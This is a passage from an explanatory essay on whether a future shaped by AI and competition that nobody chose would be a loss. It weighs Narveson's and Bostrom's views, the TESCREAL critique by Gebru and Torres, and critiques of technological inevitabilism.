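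Whether this counts as a loss depends partly on how we think about people who never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about creating more happy people. On his view, a galaxy full of unconscious machines deprives nobody of anything, and decent lives for those who do exist might be good enough. Someone who sees a loss in every happy life that could have been created but wasn't will side with Bostrom. The comparison also assumes that value keeps growing with resources. If the first thousand flourishing worlds matter much more than the next thousand, a decent future might contain most of the possible value.

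On either view, a future nobody chose need not be bad. Nobody chose for apes to evolve into humans, and few of us regret that they did. Choice matters mainly because it lets people try to avoid disasters and correct their mistakes. Some people, though, value self-government for its own sake and would see a loss even in a pleasant future that humanity had no part in choosing.

### Who benefits

Some critics object to how futurists frame the subject. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that transhumanism and several related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and the newer movements hope to improve or replace it with technology. Gebru and Torres think both rely on a narrow and discriminatory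 idea of intelligence. They also argue that visions of a cosmic future make the race to build human-level AI seem noble and draw attention away from people the race already harms, such as badly paid workers who label data. They would prefer systems built for specific tasks, which others could test against a stated purpose.

The connection with eugenics is real. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society and wrote an introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. But the history of an idea, such as the claim that copying workers would drive down wages, doesn't show whether it is true.

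Gebru and Torres also put people with opposite aims in the same group. Bostrom wants to prevent what Moravec welcomed, and Beff contrasts his movement with effective altruists who oppose human-level AI. Torres regards this as a disagreement among people who all want a posthuman civilisation in space. That is a fair description of Bostrom, who regrets the loss of resources in distant galaxies, but less fair to someone who only wants to stop competition from making human life worse.

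Other writers object to calling market outcomes neutral or inevitable. Karl Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that governments deliberately created free markets in land and labour. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff criticises technology companies for presenting what profits them as inevitable, which she calls "inevitabilism". In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that British workers gained little from industrial machinery for decades, and did much better once they organised and won political rights.

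Moravec is a good example of what these critics dislike. He told Platt that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that those who disliked progress would get used to it. But in his earlier book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that humans could now see well enough to guide evolution. He also expected governments to tax automated companies and pay everyone a pension from birth. Whether people received that pension would depend on who controlled the government, not on evolution.

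Defenders of the evolutionary argument can accept most of this. Selection can be value-neutral and still affect people unequally, just as a hurricane does the most harm to people who can't afford strong houses. The people who benefit from a contest may still be unable to stop it, because anyone who held back alone would fall behind. A future could therefore have obvious winners even though nobody chose it. The critics' objection is stronger when a few companies or governments could change course together, as they might over the pace of AI training, because not slowing down would then be a choice.
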